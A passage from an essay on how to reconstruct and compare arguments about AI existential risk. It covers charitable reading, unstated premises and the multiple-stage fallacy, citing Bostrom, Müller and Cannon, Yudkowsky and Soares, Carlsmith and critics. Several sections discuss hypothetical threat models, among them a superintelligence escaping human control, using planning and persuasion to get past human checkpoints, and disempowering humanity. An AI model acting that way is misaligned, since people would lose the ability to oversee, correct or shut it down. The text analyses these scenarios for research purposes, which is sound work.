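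The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He accepted that the two premises capture an important part of how many researchers think about the risk, but argued that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. Suppose an AI's only goal is to maximise the number of paperclips, and it considers whether it ought to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would normally mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal.

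In discussing the Go player, Häggström distinguished being able to consider a claim from being able to believe it. A superintelligence could certainly consider whether killing everyone is bad. But greater intelligence makes it harder to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then "killing everyone is bad, other things being equal" is also false, and the machine will be too clever to believe it. Häggström saw that this argument assumes there are no moral facts independent of the machine's goals. Moral realists think there are, and he left open whether they are right.

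A biologist once asked Häggström why the paperclip AI couldn't simply rise above its narrow goal. He answered that if it did, maximising paperclips had never been its real goal. This answer defends the orthogonality thesis by definition, but a critic can still ask how likely a real system is to have a final goal it can't rise above, and the thesis doesn't cover that question.

Other readers said that the standard argument uses different premises. They said that an AI might understand ethics perfectly and not care, and that most people who worry about the risk think only that superintelligence could escape human control. Müller and Cannon answered that they had tried to find the strongest argument in the literature. They confirmed that they had meant "definitely out of human control" and conceded that the argument might not need so strong a claim.

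They also offered a more formal version. Its first premise is that if there is a realistic prospect of a superintelligent AI that is out of human control and can have any goals, then there is an existential risk from AI. Its second premise is that there is such a prospect, and it concludes that there is an existential risk from AI. This version is valid, so the objection they had earlier called a fault in the reasoning is now a doubt about the second premise, because they suspect that no single system could fit both descriptions.

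An argument assembled from the best parts of a literature may be one that nobody in that literature makes. Müller and Cannon drop Bostrom's "may" and "in principle" from their premises, although they explain that they take his "more or less" to exclude only paradoxical goals, such as wanting to become less intelligent. They also have no premise about resources or instrumental convergence, so nothing in their argument explains why a machine with strange goals would harm anyone. The premise set for *Superintelligence* includes both. Refuting the two-premise argument therefore does not refute Bostrom's, even though they quote his book more than any other on the danger.

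Müller and Cannon were right about the ambiguity, however. Bostrom uses both definitions, and he needs a further premise to connect them, namely that nothing else included in superintelligence rules out goals that are deadly to humans. A weak version of that premise is enough to conclude that there is a risk. There only has to be a worrying chance that a machine able to reflect on its goals would keep deadly ones. Müller and Cannon's evidence that people sometimes revise their goals shows that a machine might do so too. To dismiss the risk, they would need to show that it almost certainly would and that its new goals would spare people, yet many thoughtful people have kept cruel goals all their lives.

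So the two premises are not enough, but a third that is easy to state would fill the gap. The exchange leaves open how probable the third premise is, which depends partly on moral realism and partly on how people build the machines. It also shows the danger of reading charitably one premise at a time. Müller and Cannon looked for a meaning that made each premise true, and the resulting argument was invalid. A charitable reading of the whole argument would first look for a meaning that the premises could share, as their second attempt does.

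### Charity to the critics

Readers who interpret Bostrom charitably may be less charitable to the people who disagree with him. Charity to one side can even be unfair to the other, which Lewiński calls the paradox of charity. In his example, a student says the weekend wasn't so bad because "some of us" got into a sold-out concert, and a friend disputes it. The student wins easily if "some" can mean one person, but the friend may win if it means at least three, so no reading is the most charitable to both. Lewiński therefore wants analysts to use charity only when the text and its context leave real doubt, and then to decide from the context which side gets the benefit.

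Critics of the idea that AI is an existential risk have mostly made their case in interviews, opinion pieces and blog posts. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) thought that the critics' arguments had therefore not received a proper academic hearing, so in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* they wrote out three of them as premises and conclusions. They said that they were less concerned with exegetical accuracy and were not attributing the premises to anyone in particular. In all three cases, a small change in the wording affects how strong the critics' argument is.

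The Distraction Argument starts from the claim that talk about existential risk has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, lets companies turn attention to the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. The next premise is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. The conclusion is that it does distract from that harm. Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that such talk causes the effects. The success of ChatGPT, for instance, is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment. But they grant that the effects could produce *some* distraction, and their version of the conclusion does not specify how much, so even a slight distraction would make it true. The conclusion should specify a serious distraction, which is presumably what the critics mean, since a slight one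 would hardly merit an editorial in *Nature*.

The Argument from Human Frailty starts from the premise that human weakness, such as recklessness or poor judgment, is necessary for AI to pose an existential risk. Reducing that weakness would therefore reduce the risk. On this argument, people have good reasons to reduce it anyway, so there is little need to spend much on studying AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues object that frailty may be necessary for some existential risks from AI but not all. If a defender of the argument replies that every disaster with a technology involves some human failing, the premise becomes trivial.

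This is a good objection to "necessary". But Swoboda and colleagues themselves describe the critics as holding that the most pressing risks are *more likely* to come from accidents and misuse than from a power-hungry machine. A premise that most of the risk depends on human frailty would be closer to this view, and the objection would not refute it. That premise supports only the more modest conclusion that human failings should come first, which may be all that many of the critics wanted.

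The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument combines points made by several critics. The psychologist Steven Pinker's answer to the threat of a doomsday computer is "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues point out that a superintelligence would depend on people for power and chips until the economy was fully automated, which gives humanity many chances to reconsider. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice a computer trying to exterminate them and turn it off. Swoboda and colleagues turn these points into a list of checkpoints, and the argument's conclusion is that people can prevent the threat by making appropriate decisions at them. They then argue that checkpoints after the arrival of superintelligence are unpromising, because a superintelligence would be good enough at planning and persuasion to get past them.

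That may well defeat Schmidt's suggestion, but it doesn't affect Pinker's, which applies before anyone has built the machine. Many people worried about AI could also accept Pinker's conclusion. Swoboda and colleagues note that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development applied the same principle. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty because they think people can still decide not to build superintelligence. An analyst comparing the two sides should record Pinker's and Schmidt's claims separately, just as a defender of Bostrom would not want him to answer for everything Good or Russell wrote.

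### Charity when the aim is comparison

Govier warned that a reader can add enough premises to the surviving fragments of an ancient Greek philosopher such as Heraclitus to make them plausible to modern philosophers. The result uses his themes but does not analyze his arguments. Readers of texts about AI face the same temptation, even though the texts are much more recent, and it is stronger when they have just read a later text on the same subject.

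A charitable reader could end up rewriting Bostrom's short argument in chapter 8, because it has a gap between the orthogonality thesis and the claim that the first superintelligence could easily have inhuman goals. Someone who has read the 2025 book could fill that gap with its premise that builders grow an AI by training and cannot choose what it ends up wanting. Filling the gap gives a different history of the argument than leaving it open.

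| Treatment of Bostrom's passage | Reason for expecting bad goals, 2014 | Reason for expecting bad goals, 2025 | Apparent history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best reading the text allows | Intelligence does not rule them out; a further reason is missing | Builders cannot choose what training produces | The later authors add a reason |
| Repair with the later idea | Builders cannot choose what training produces | The same | Nothing has changed |
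| Hostile reading | Every goal is as likely as any other | Builders cannot choose what training produces | The old argument has given way to a new one |

If another chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014) supplies the missing reason, the analyst should use it, but should not add a reason from 2025, however well it fits, because it isn't part of that text. The hostile reading, in which Bostrom claims that all goals are equally likely, is just as misleading, because he never said this. Using Müller and Cannon's argument as a summary of the 2014 book would similarly distort the comparison. Their premise set has nothing about training or having only one try, and the set for the 2025 book has no premise about orthogonality, so the two books would seem to have very little in common.

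A summary of the whole field can also introduce later ideas into a text. Swoboda and colleagues describe Carlsmith's report as being about AI disempowering humanity and "ultimately leading to human extinction". They then propose to treat existential risk mainly as the risk of human extinction, since most current discussion is about extinction. But Carlsmith's argument requires only permanent disempowerment, which billions of people might survive. Anyone who relied on their description would think that Carlsmith's report and *If Anyone Builds It* reach the same conclusion.

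Scriven advised critics to fix small faults in an argument because the author could easily fix them later. This prudential reason for charity works against a reader who is comparing texts and wants to know whether, and when, the author fixed them. Correcting a fault while reconstructing the 2014 text hides any later correction by the author. Adler's severe test has a similar effect, since a reader who turns both texts into the strongest case for the same conclusion will probably write much the same premises twice.

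Treating both texts equally is therefore necessary but not enough. An analyst who repairs every text until it is convincing will make them all resemble the analyst's own views, and so find more agreement among the authors than there is. Govier warned that with too much charity we look for others and "find only ourselves". Reading both texts with equal hostility also distorts the comparison, because it turns every careless phrase into a separate claim.

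For comparison, charity should mean choosing the reading that each text best supports, given what its author could have known and meant at the time. The analyst should use plausibility only to choose between readings that are equally well supported. If the reasoning has a gap that neither the text nor its context fills, the premise set should show it. The analyst can still propose a repair, which may greatly affect whether the argument is any good, but should put it in a separate version labeled with the name of whoever made it.

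When a reading is in doubt, the analyst can ask the author, and Stevens recommends inviting corrections wherever possible. But she also observes that people may change their reasoning in response to an interpretation without noticing. Lewiński adds that the person asked may be vague, mistaken or even dishonest about what they meant. If Bostrom explained today what he meant by "could easily" in 2014, his explanation would be evidence about the book, but the analyst should date it to the day he gave it. If two readings of the phrase still seemed equally good, the analyst should make the comparison with each of them, because a claim that appears in both books on only one reading has not been shown to persist.

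## Premises the text does not state

An analyst who finds a gap in an argument has to decide whether the author reasoned badly or left a premise implicit. Gaps are far too common to treat them all as mistakes. Hitchcock reports in *The Problem of Missing Premisses* that the conclusion followed logically from the stated reasons in 6% of arguments sampled from scholarly books and 7.7% of those sampled from calls to radio talk shows.

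### Needed premises and used premises

Burke (1985), in *Unstated Premises*, gives the example of someone who says that a wine can't be Port, because if it were, it would be sweet. The speaker has left out two claims. One is "This wine isn't sweet," without which the conclusion doesn't follow. The other is "Port is sweet," which isn't needed for the conclusion to follow but gives the listener more reason to believe what the speaker said. The philosopher Robert Ennis called the first kind of claim a gap-filler and the second a back-up.

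In a 1982 paper, Ennis also distinguished needed assumptions from used ones. A needed assumption is one the argument requires to be a good argument. A used assumption is one the author reasoned from, consciously or not. An analyst can look for needed assumptions by studying the argument alone, but finding used assumptions requires asking which unstated belief best explains why this person wrote these words in this situation.

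The premise a speaker assumed can differ from the premise that would make the argument valid. In *Enthymematic Arguments* (1985), Hitchcock considers the argument "All socialists support trade unions, so you are a socialist." The speaker presumably assumed that the listener supports trade unions, but the conclusion still doesn't follow, since people who aren't socialists can support them too. To make it follow, Hitchcock's method adds the premise that the listener belongs to every group whose members all support trade unions. Hardly anyone would accept this premise, and the speaker surely never thought of it.

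The reader's purpose determines which kind of unstated premise matters. Someone deciding whether AI is likely to kill everyone wants to know which premises the argument requires. Someone tracing how the argument has changed since 2014 wants to know which premises each author used, or at least was committed to. Burke mentions a proposal by Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst to look for what listeners can hold a speaker to, whatever the speaker had in mind, but he thinks an analyst should ultimately look for either the intended argument or the strongest one. For a published text, though, the author's commitments are often as close as an analyst can get to the intended argument.

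### Many fillers for one gap

Aristotle's example of an unstated premise is about an athlete named Doreius. To show that Doreius has won a contest with a crown as its prize, he wrote, it is enough to say that he has won at the Olympics. At least three premises would fill the gap:

1. If Doreius has won at the Olympics, he has won a crowned contest.
2. Everyone who has won at the Olympics has won a crowned contest.
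3. The Olympics are a crowned contest.

Each premise is stronger than the one before. Hitchcock shows that the second could be true and the third false if the Olympics awarded no crown but admitted only athletes who had already won one elsewhere. Aristotle thought hearers would supply the third because everybody knew it.

Burke shows that choosing the most plausible filler always leads back to the first, the bare conditional. Any premise that makes the argument valid entails the bare conditional, and a claim can't be more plausible than something it entails, at least once people have noticed the entailment. But Burke distinguishes how plausible a claim is from how plausible it is that the author believed it. An ancient Greek is much more likely to have had the third premise in mind than the first. The weakest sufficient filler is therefore the safest choice when stating what the argument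 needs, but it is often a poor guess at what the author used.

Some philosophers think the text narrows the choice. Gough and Tindale (1985), in *'Hidden' or 'Missing' Premises*, want analysts to be archaeologists who dig premises out of a text, not architects who add them. For example, from the argument that abortion isn't murder because the soul enters the body with the first breath, they extract the hidden premise that only beings with souls can be murder victims. The writer probably believed this, but a narrower premise about fetuses would also fill the gap, without committing the writer to a claim about anyone else. Gough and Tindale admit that the decision to stop adding premises is subjective.

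Burke advises analysts to add a premise only if they accept it, and otherwise to criticise the step from reasons to conclusion. Adding a strong premise and then refuting it achieves little if a weaker premise would have supported the conclusion equally well. This advice is sensible for judging an argument, the only purpose for which Burke offers it. It would make a comparison of texts unreliable, because an optimist and a pessimist about AI would add different premises to the same book.

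### A premise or a rule?

Hitchcock doubts that most arguments with gaps have an unstated premise. He once reasoned that a house would be easy to find because it was just off the main road, and he wasn't aware of having left anything out. He was also suspicious of a theory that would make nearly everyone's arguments incomplete. He prefers to say that people reason in accordance with a rule, which they don't have to state any more than they have to state the rules of logic.

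His example is the argument that Depo-Provera, a contraceptive drug, is safe because it is effective. A critic can reply that the same reasoning would make the Dalkon Shield safe, when that contraceptive was effective but unsafe. This reply refutes the unstated general rule that effective contraceptives are safe.

The method also works on arguments about AI. Suppose someone says that a superintelligence will have long-term goals because people will train it to succeed. The unstated rule can't be that every AI trained to succeed has long-term goals, because AlphaZero, the program that taught itself Go, had no goals beyond the end of the game. The rule has to be narrower, perhaps covering only AIs that people train to succeed at long and varied projects. Hitchcock allows the context to narrow a rule like this. In his later chapter, Ennis is on the way to Detroit airport with Michael Scriven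 and says that they should turn right because the sign for Chicago points right. He is relying on a rule that applies only to that stretch of road, since continuing to follow signs for Chicago would take them past the airport.

Anyone comparing premise sets should still write the rule down, as a line in square brackets. Otherwise, two texts could have the same premises but rely on different rules, and the comparison would not show the difference.

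### Four tests on one candidate

In her review for The Argument, Kelsey Piper says that *If Anyone Builds It* relies on the implicit premise that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without giving it the power to pursue long-term goals of its own. An analyst can test a candidate premise like this in four ways.

The quickest way to test whether an argument needs an unstated premise is to deny the premise and see whether the argument fails. Suppose a company could build a superintelligence that answered questions brilliantly and wanted nothing. LawZero's *The Scientist AI* describes a similar design, which estimates probabilities and explores hypotheses but "lacks ambitions of its own". If people could build a superintelligence like that and survive, the book's title claim would be in doubt. Piper makes the same point about a superintelligence that only cures cancer and invents cheap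 clean energy. The argument therefore needs a premise that rules out such systems.

But it doesn't need everything in her version. The book's thesis covers only superintelligence built with anything remotely like current techniques, so a harmless machine built soon by some very different method would refute Piper's premise but not the book's thesis. The "long-term" part of the candidate is what Ennis calls a back-up. It supports line 5 of the book's premise set, that keeping people alive would not be part of the best way for the AI to get what it wants. An AI that only wanted to finish a calculation in the next ten seconds would probably gain nothing by killing everyone.

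Passing the test is not enough to make a claim a premise. Burke points out that infinitely many things have to be true for an inference to be justified, including that there is at least one inference, and a reconstruction should not list them.

An author's replies to objections show which version of an unstated premise they would accept. On the book's website, in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether an AI could cure Alzheimer's disease without persistence, planning and experiments of its own. They answer "Possibly", since some simple drug discoveries might be enough. They think curing cancer is more likely to require a deeper understanding of biology, though they find it hard to be sure. Curing ageing looks to them like a job for a dogged, goal-oriented AI. The general claim in *Resources for Chapter 3* is only that AIs with impressive enough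 abilities will tend to end up wanting things. These claims are weaker than saying there is no other way to build a superintelligence.

The same page lists "Must more advanced AIs want things?" among the topics the book itself covers. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a sceptical blog post, also finds an argument about AI wants in the book's third chapter. The book therefore states the weaker claim, and only Piper's stronger version could be implicit.

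Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* instead finds the claim in the book's definition of intelligence as the ability to predict and steer the world. It objects that an economist can understand markets without directing them. If the definition requires steering, a machine that only predicts is not a superintelligence in the book's sense and can't refute the claim in the book's title. But then that claim doesn't establish whether the machine would be safe. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the two abilities separately in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on their website, where they note that almost any good method of predicting a webcam's view of the sky will give similar results. They haven't confused prediction with steering, though their definition may still require both.

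A third test is what else the author has written. Hitchcock notes that the classicist Jonathan Barnes routinely draws on all of Aristotle's works to fill the gaps in Aristotle's arguments. Yudkowsky's 2022 list takes instrumental convergence for granted. That thesis is about agents with goals, so he very probably believed in 2022 that a dangerous AI would have goals. The list is much weaker evidence that he thought nobody could build any other kind. It also predates the book by three years, and only one of the book's two authors wrote it, so it can support a reading of the book without settling it.

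The last test is to ask the author, which readers of the book can do through its website. Asking "Do you assume that a superintelligence must have long-term goals?" suggests a premise for the author to agree with, so it would be better to ask whether everyone would still die if a company built a superintelligence that only answered questions. Even then, if Hitchcock is right that people don't notice omitting premises, an author may work out the answer only when asked and sincerely remember it as an old belief. The answer is therefore good evidence of what the author accepts now, but weaker evidence of what they used when writing.

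The wording of a premise also affects which conclusion it can support. Collier describes safety researchers who worry that AIs will form goals and carry out long-term plans because every major laboratory is trying to build AIs that can do this. This premise would allow for a harmless superintelligence while giving people good reason to fear other superintelligences.

| Version of the premise | Whose wording or reading | With the other premises, does it support "if anyone builds it, everyone dies"? | Does it help the case for a treaty? |
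|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can soon build a superintelligence without the power to pursue long-term goals | Piper | Yes, for anything built soon | Yes |
| Building very capable AIs tends to make them want things | Yudkowsky and Soares, online | Only if the claim becomes "everyone probably dies" | Yes |
| Laboratories are trying to build AIs with goals and long-term plans | Researchers Collier describes | No, since somebody might build another kind | Yes, since one dangerous system may be enough |
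| Superintelligence includes steering by definition | Reason | Yes, but only for machines that steer | Yes, for those machines |

The book's premise set should keep the stated claim that a mind trained to succeed comes to want things. Piper's stronger premise belongs in a separate version labeled with her name.

### Implicit premises in 493 podcast episodes

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, looked for implicit premises on a much larger scale. They studied what guests said about AI in the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, a series of long interviews, except two they couldn't obtain. They posted the study in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026.

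Language models summarised each guest's views on the risks and effects of AI. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, then separately divided each summary into conclusions and premises, and a third, GPT-4.1, compared the results and made the final choice. In the revised study, 76% of the 1,943 conclusions about AI risk rest on at least one implicit premise. The rate varies greatly with the type of premise.

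| Type of premise | What it is about | Share left implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | What will happen | 4.9% |
| Factual | What is or was the case | 9.1% |
| Causal | What leads to what | 32.3% |
| Definitional | What a term means or includes | 39.7% |
| Evaluative | What is good or bad | 42.5% |

Speakers state most of their premises. Factual premises are 40.9% of the total and causal ones 28.4%, so between 14% and 26% of all premises must be implicit, depending on how the other three types divide the rest. The 76% is higher because a chain of reasoning counts towards it if even one premise is unstated, and a typical chain has about five.

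People leave about a third of their causal premises unstated. This is probably the most important figure for debates about extinction, because people disagree about causal claims most often. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for the disagreements that did not depend on any other disagreement. On average, 40.1% of these were causal and 25.7% were about forecasts.

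All these figures depend on Koçak and colleagues' assumption that speakers, honest or not, intended their reasons to support their conclusions. Under that assumption, a gap in an argument is evidence of an unstated premise. If a guest reasoned badly, the models may supply a premise that the guest never held. The instructions also favored finding such premises, since they required the models to extract implicit premises and then check their output for missing ones. The rate for evaluative premises may be high partly because a value judgment is easy to add to almost any argument about risk.

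Some of the additions are nearly unavoidable. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, argued that extraordinary claims require extraordinary proof. The models added that claims about AI destroying humanity are extraordinary. Without a premise like this, his principle would have no bearing on the subject. Other additions are more debatable. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, argued that guaranteeing permanent safety would mean keeping the most complex software ever written free of bugs for a hundred years or more. The models added that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. He may well believe this, but it is a claim about the past. His conclusion that the problem is effectively unsolvable requires a claim about what people could ever do.

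Two doctoral students checked the models' work by extracting reasoning from 30 of the summaries themselves, then reviewing what the models had extracted from the same ones. One or both students were only partly satisfied with 11 of the 109 chains in the November 2025 output. Both fully accepted 196 of the 200 chains in the June 2026 output, and neither found anything invented.

This is good evidence that the chains fit the summaries. But models wrote the summaries, and the students did not compare the chains with the transcripts, so they could not have caught mistakes the models made while summarising. The students also did not ask the guests whether they held the premises. Accepting one filler does not rule out the others, either. Two careful readers could both approve "the Olympics are a crowned contest" without considering whether a weaker premise would be enough.

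### What silence can mean

Koçak and colleagues also compare Yampolskiy with Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who thinks people overstate the risk of catastrophe. They conclude that the two men don't disagree about values, because both treat human extinction as unacceptable. This is almost certainly right, but neither man's chain contains an evaluative premise, stated or implicit, so the conclusion relies on the general knowledge that few people want humanity to die out. The same inference would be risky for a less obvious question of value, such as whether a future run by AIs could be as good as one run by people.

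When a claim is missing from a text, the author may have abandoned it, taken it for granted or not needed it. Good abandoned the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine, but readers know this only from his 1998 note. Yudkowsky says in the preamble to his list that he takes orthogonality for granted. Carlsmith's argument doesn't require a single machine to dominate the world, so we can't tell from his premises whether he expects this to happen.

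Supposing that an unstated claim is false helps show why the author left it out. If the argument then fails, the author probably took the claim for granted or overlooked the gap. If the argument still works, the author may have abandoned the claim or not needed it. An analyst needs evidence to call the claim abandoned, such as a retraction or a later statement that contradicts it, because an author can stop relying on a claim while still believing it.

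If Aristotle was right that speakers leave out what their hearers already know, an author may omit a claim when writing for specialists and state it when writing for everyone else. The premise set for the 2025 book includes a line about training producing wants, and the set for the 2022 list does not. This may be because people on LessWrong had been discussing the goals of AI systems for years, while most buyers of a popular book had not. A table comparing the two texts should therefore mark the premise for 2022 as "not stated, probably taken for granted", with the evidence beside it. A plain "no" would suggest that the author's view had changed, when the difference probably comes from the audience.

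## How many premises there are and how they are joined

When an analyst writes down an argument's implicit premises, a reader who multiplies the probabilities of all the premises may arrive at a lower figure for the conclusion, even though the author's reasoning hasn't changed. Whether that is a mistake depends on how the premises support the conclusion.

Premises are jointly needed when the argument fails if any one of them is false. "The boiler has lost pressure" and "if it has lost pressure, the radiators will stay cold" are both needed to conclude that the radiators will stay cold. Reasons give independent support when each supports the same claim without the others. A gauge reading zero and a puddle under the boiler both suggest lost pressure, and the puddle is still evidence if the gauge turns out to be broken. Alternative routes are different events that would each produce the same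 outcome. Lost pressure would leave the radiators cold, but so would a failed pump or an empty oil tank.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Six joint steps at 80% each | 0.8⁶ | 26% |
| Two joint steps at 80% each | 0.8² | 64% |
| Three independent routes at 20% each | 1 − 0.8³ | 49% |

Each joint step has an 80% chance given that the earlier steps have happened. The 49% figure holds if the three routes are independent. If they always happened together or not at all, the chance of at least one would be 20%, and if no two could happen together, it would be 60%.

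Independent reasons need a different calculation, because they are evidence for a single claim. Suppose the householder is at first 20% sure that the boiler has lost pressure, and that each clue is four times as likely if it has as if it hasn't. The gauge raises the probability to 50%, and the puddle then raises it to 80%. Multiplying the probabilities of the two reasons, as if they were steps, would wrongly make the second clue lower the total.

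### Splitting a step

Splitting an argument into more premises shouldn't change its overall probability, because the probability that A and B both happen is the probability of A times the probability of B given A. Someone who thinks a step is 64% likely can split it into two parts at 80% each, or into one at 90% and one at about 71%, and the product is still 64%.

People often give similar probabilities to claims that sound reasonable but uncertain. Someone who gives each such claim 80% and multiplies the results will get 80% for a step stated as one premise, 64% if it is split into two and 41% if it is split into four.

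People also forget to update on the earlier steps. For example, six steps might all depend on how careless AI developers are. If the developers are careless, each step is 95% likely, and if they are careful, each is 65% likely. A reader who thinks the two cases equally probable will give each step 80% on its own, and multiplying the six gives 26%. The correct probability that all six happen is the average of 0.95⁶ and 0.65⁶, which is 41%. Once five steps have happened, the developers are probably careless, and the reader should put the sixth at 91%.

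### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He had listed six stages Trump would have to get through and gave him a 50% chance of getting through each. By March 2016 Trump was past the first four. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of the nomination, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

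Yudkowsky used this case to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone lists stages on the way to an outcome, multiplies their probabilities and gets a small number. He described three errors behind it. People don't estimate each stage's probability on the assumption that the earlier stages have happened, or they try to but update too little. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome. They also prefer middling probabilities, so a long enough list can make anything look unlikely. He added that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

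The markets' 74% is evidence against Silver's assumption that a candidate who had won four stages would still have only an even chance at each of the remaining two. It does not prove that 2% was a bad forecast in 2015, and Yudkowsky granted that a low estimate might have been reasonable then.

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of how likely cryonics was to work (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them later). Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities throughout, and had left out alternative routes because he thought one route was much more likely than the others. He also wanted to see more examples of people using the method, and whether it had helped them, before anyone called it a fallacy. A commenter still thought Kaufman might not have updated enough, because if cryonics companies kept bodies frozen for long enough, that would suggest cryonics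 had become big and successful, which would make most of the later obstacles look smaller.

Some commenters on Yudkowsky's post complained that the name makes it easy to dismiss an argument just for having stages. The complaint is fair, because all three errors are errors in the numbers, and a reader has to show that the writer made one. The wiki article *multiple stage fallacy* calls it only a "purported" fallacy. Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), treated Yudkowsky's list as a list of ways to get a predictive model wrong.

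People can also make the opposite mistake of failing to multiply the probabilities in a chain of independent events. Van Gelder (2016) discusses this finding in *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, and thinks Yudkowsky's analysis may help explain it. Perhaps people are used to chains in which success at one stage is evidence of success at the next, and expect the same when the stages are independent. If ten independent steps each have a 90% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is only about 35%.

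### Soares's comments and Carlsmith's replies

Soares raised Yudkowsky's objection to the Carlsmith report in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, arguing that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% fell between the results for three steps and six, and Soares worried that the report's probabilities came mostly from this effect. He then tested himself on both of Carlsmith's lists.

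| | Three premises | Six premises |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds on every premise | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| Carlsmith | 4.6% | 5.1% |
| Soares | 77% | 69% |

Soares's estimate fell by eight points when the list got longer, as he had predicted. He concluded that he had not fully corrected for the effect of the list's length, and that his real probability was higher than both estimates. Carlsmith's two estimates hardly differ, and the one from his longer list is higher. This is only weak evidence in his favour, because he had tried to keep his numbers consistent and said he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

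Eight points is also small compared with the gap between 5% and 77%. On the three-premise list, Soares gave 95% to the premise that alignment would be much harder than building something dangerous but attractive, while Carlsmith gave it 35%. Soares thought the gap showed a serious disagreement about AI. Carlsmith explained it by saying he gave more weight to the optimistic side of many separate questions, such as how easy alignment is, how fast AI improves and how competently people respond. The length of the list could explain at most part of the gap.

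Carlsmith had also reversed his argument to estimate the probability that humanity would avoid the catastrophe, and got about 95%. Soares did not find this helpful, because in that version any one of the premises is enough for survival, so even odds on each of six would give survival a probability of 63 in 64. He proposed a version in which survival needs several things at once: at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy alignment problem (75%) and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and competently (60%). The product is 22.5%. He used these numbers, which were not his own estimates, to show that the answer depends heavily on whether catastrophe or survival is the outcome that requires every premise to hold.

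In his replies, which appear alongside the comments, Carlsmith accepts some of this. He finds the survival version useful but points out that it assumes humanity needs all three things. A less competent research community might still solve an easy problem, for example. If humanity had a 40% chance of surviving if at least one of the three were missing, its total chance of survival would be about 54%, not 22.5%.

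Carlsmith thought that arguments differ in how many separate things they require. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities of those events. Where a single cause links several stages, the analyst should make that cause a premise. In Silver's forecast, that premise might have been that Trump was a very effective campaigner, with some allowance for his winning without being one. For AI, Carlsmith suggested three possible links: very fast progress, general incompetence, or Yudkowsky being right about most things. But he doubted that the difficulty of alignment has much to do with how soon powerful AI arrives. He thought even the simplest case for catastrophe has about three separate parts: AI arrives, alignment is a real problem, and people fail to solve it and die.

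Carlsmith was sympathetic to the objection on one premise, full disempowerment. Soares thought it would be hard for an AI to do a trillion dollars of damage without also being able to kill everyone, and Carlsmith had been thinking of revising his credence in that premise to reflect a closer link between the two. The objection works well here because it identifies two particular stages and gives a reason why one makes the other likely.

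Carlsmith had already raised the opposite concern in his report, warning that very few premises can hide how much an argument requires. He added that biases in multiplying estimates don't show that some other method is better.

### Is ruin disjunctive?

A disjunctive claim has the form "A or B or C". In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), Soares put the probability of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. He thought survival was a small target for humanity to hit, and complained that people thought he saw catastrophe that way.

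He lists three things that have to go right. The state of the world must allow somebody to use AI to make things good, which includes giving a leading organisation enough time. Researchers must solve the technical problem and notice every lethal difficulty early enough to deal with it. The organisation that develops the technology first must be able to tell real solutions from fake ones, under great pressure and without leaking it.

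If survival needs A, B and C, then the failure of A, B or C leads to ruin. "Survival is conjunctive" and "ruin is disjunctive" are therefore the same claim, and neither supports the other. Soares has to show that each item is necessary, but he concedes that some trade off, since a good enough technical solution might make up for poor coordination.

He also anticipated the charge that he was committing the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He agreed that his items are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances. However many problems he listed, his estimate of that chance could not fall below the probability that he was wrong about humanity's competence. But he thought he was unlikely to be wrong, citing the American government's response to COVID-19. His case therefore depends much more on this one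 judgment about people than on the length of the list, and a critic would do better to dispute that judgment than to remove items from the list.

A commenter called titotal pointed out that every route to ruin also relied on another, unlisted premise, that a rogue AI would defeat humanity. Soares treated this as nearly certain. Bensinger replied with reasons to think human intelligence is easy to surpass, such as how quickly AI overtook people at Go. Whether or not those reasons are good enough, ruin requires both a failure on Soares's list and an AI that wins, so the argument is partly conjunctive.

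A shared assumption can lower the chance that at least one route occurs. With three routes at 20% each, that chance is 49% if they are independent. Suppose instead that each has a 40% chance if somebody builds a superintelligence and no chance if nobody does, and that building one is 50% likely. Each route is still 20% likely overall, but the chance of at least one is now 39%. Anyone who becomes convinced that nobody will build a superintelligence must then reject all three routes.

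Effective Altruism Forum user TFD describes a related error in *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage fallacy*. If a person slightly overestimates the probability of each of many ways something could happen, the total comes out far too high. Ten mutually exclusive routes add up to 70% at 7% each, but only 30% at 3% each, and few readers could tell whether 7% or 3% was right for any one route. TFD notes that people seldom write out the sum and just call the case disjunctive, so readers have no number to check.

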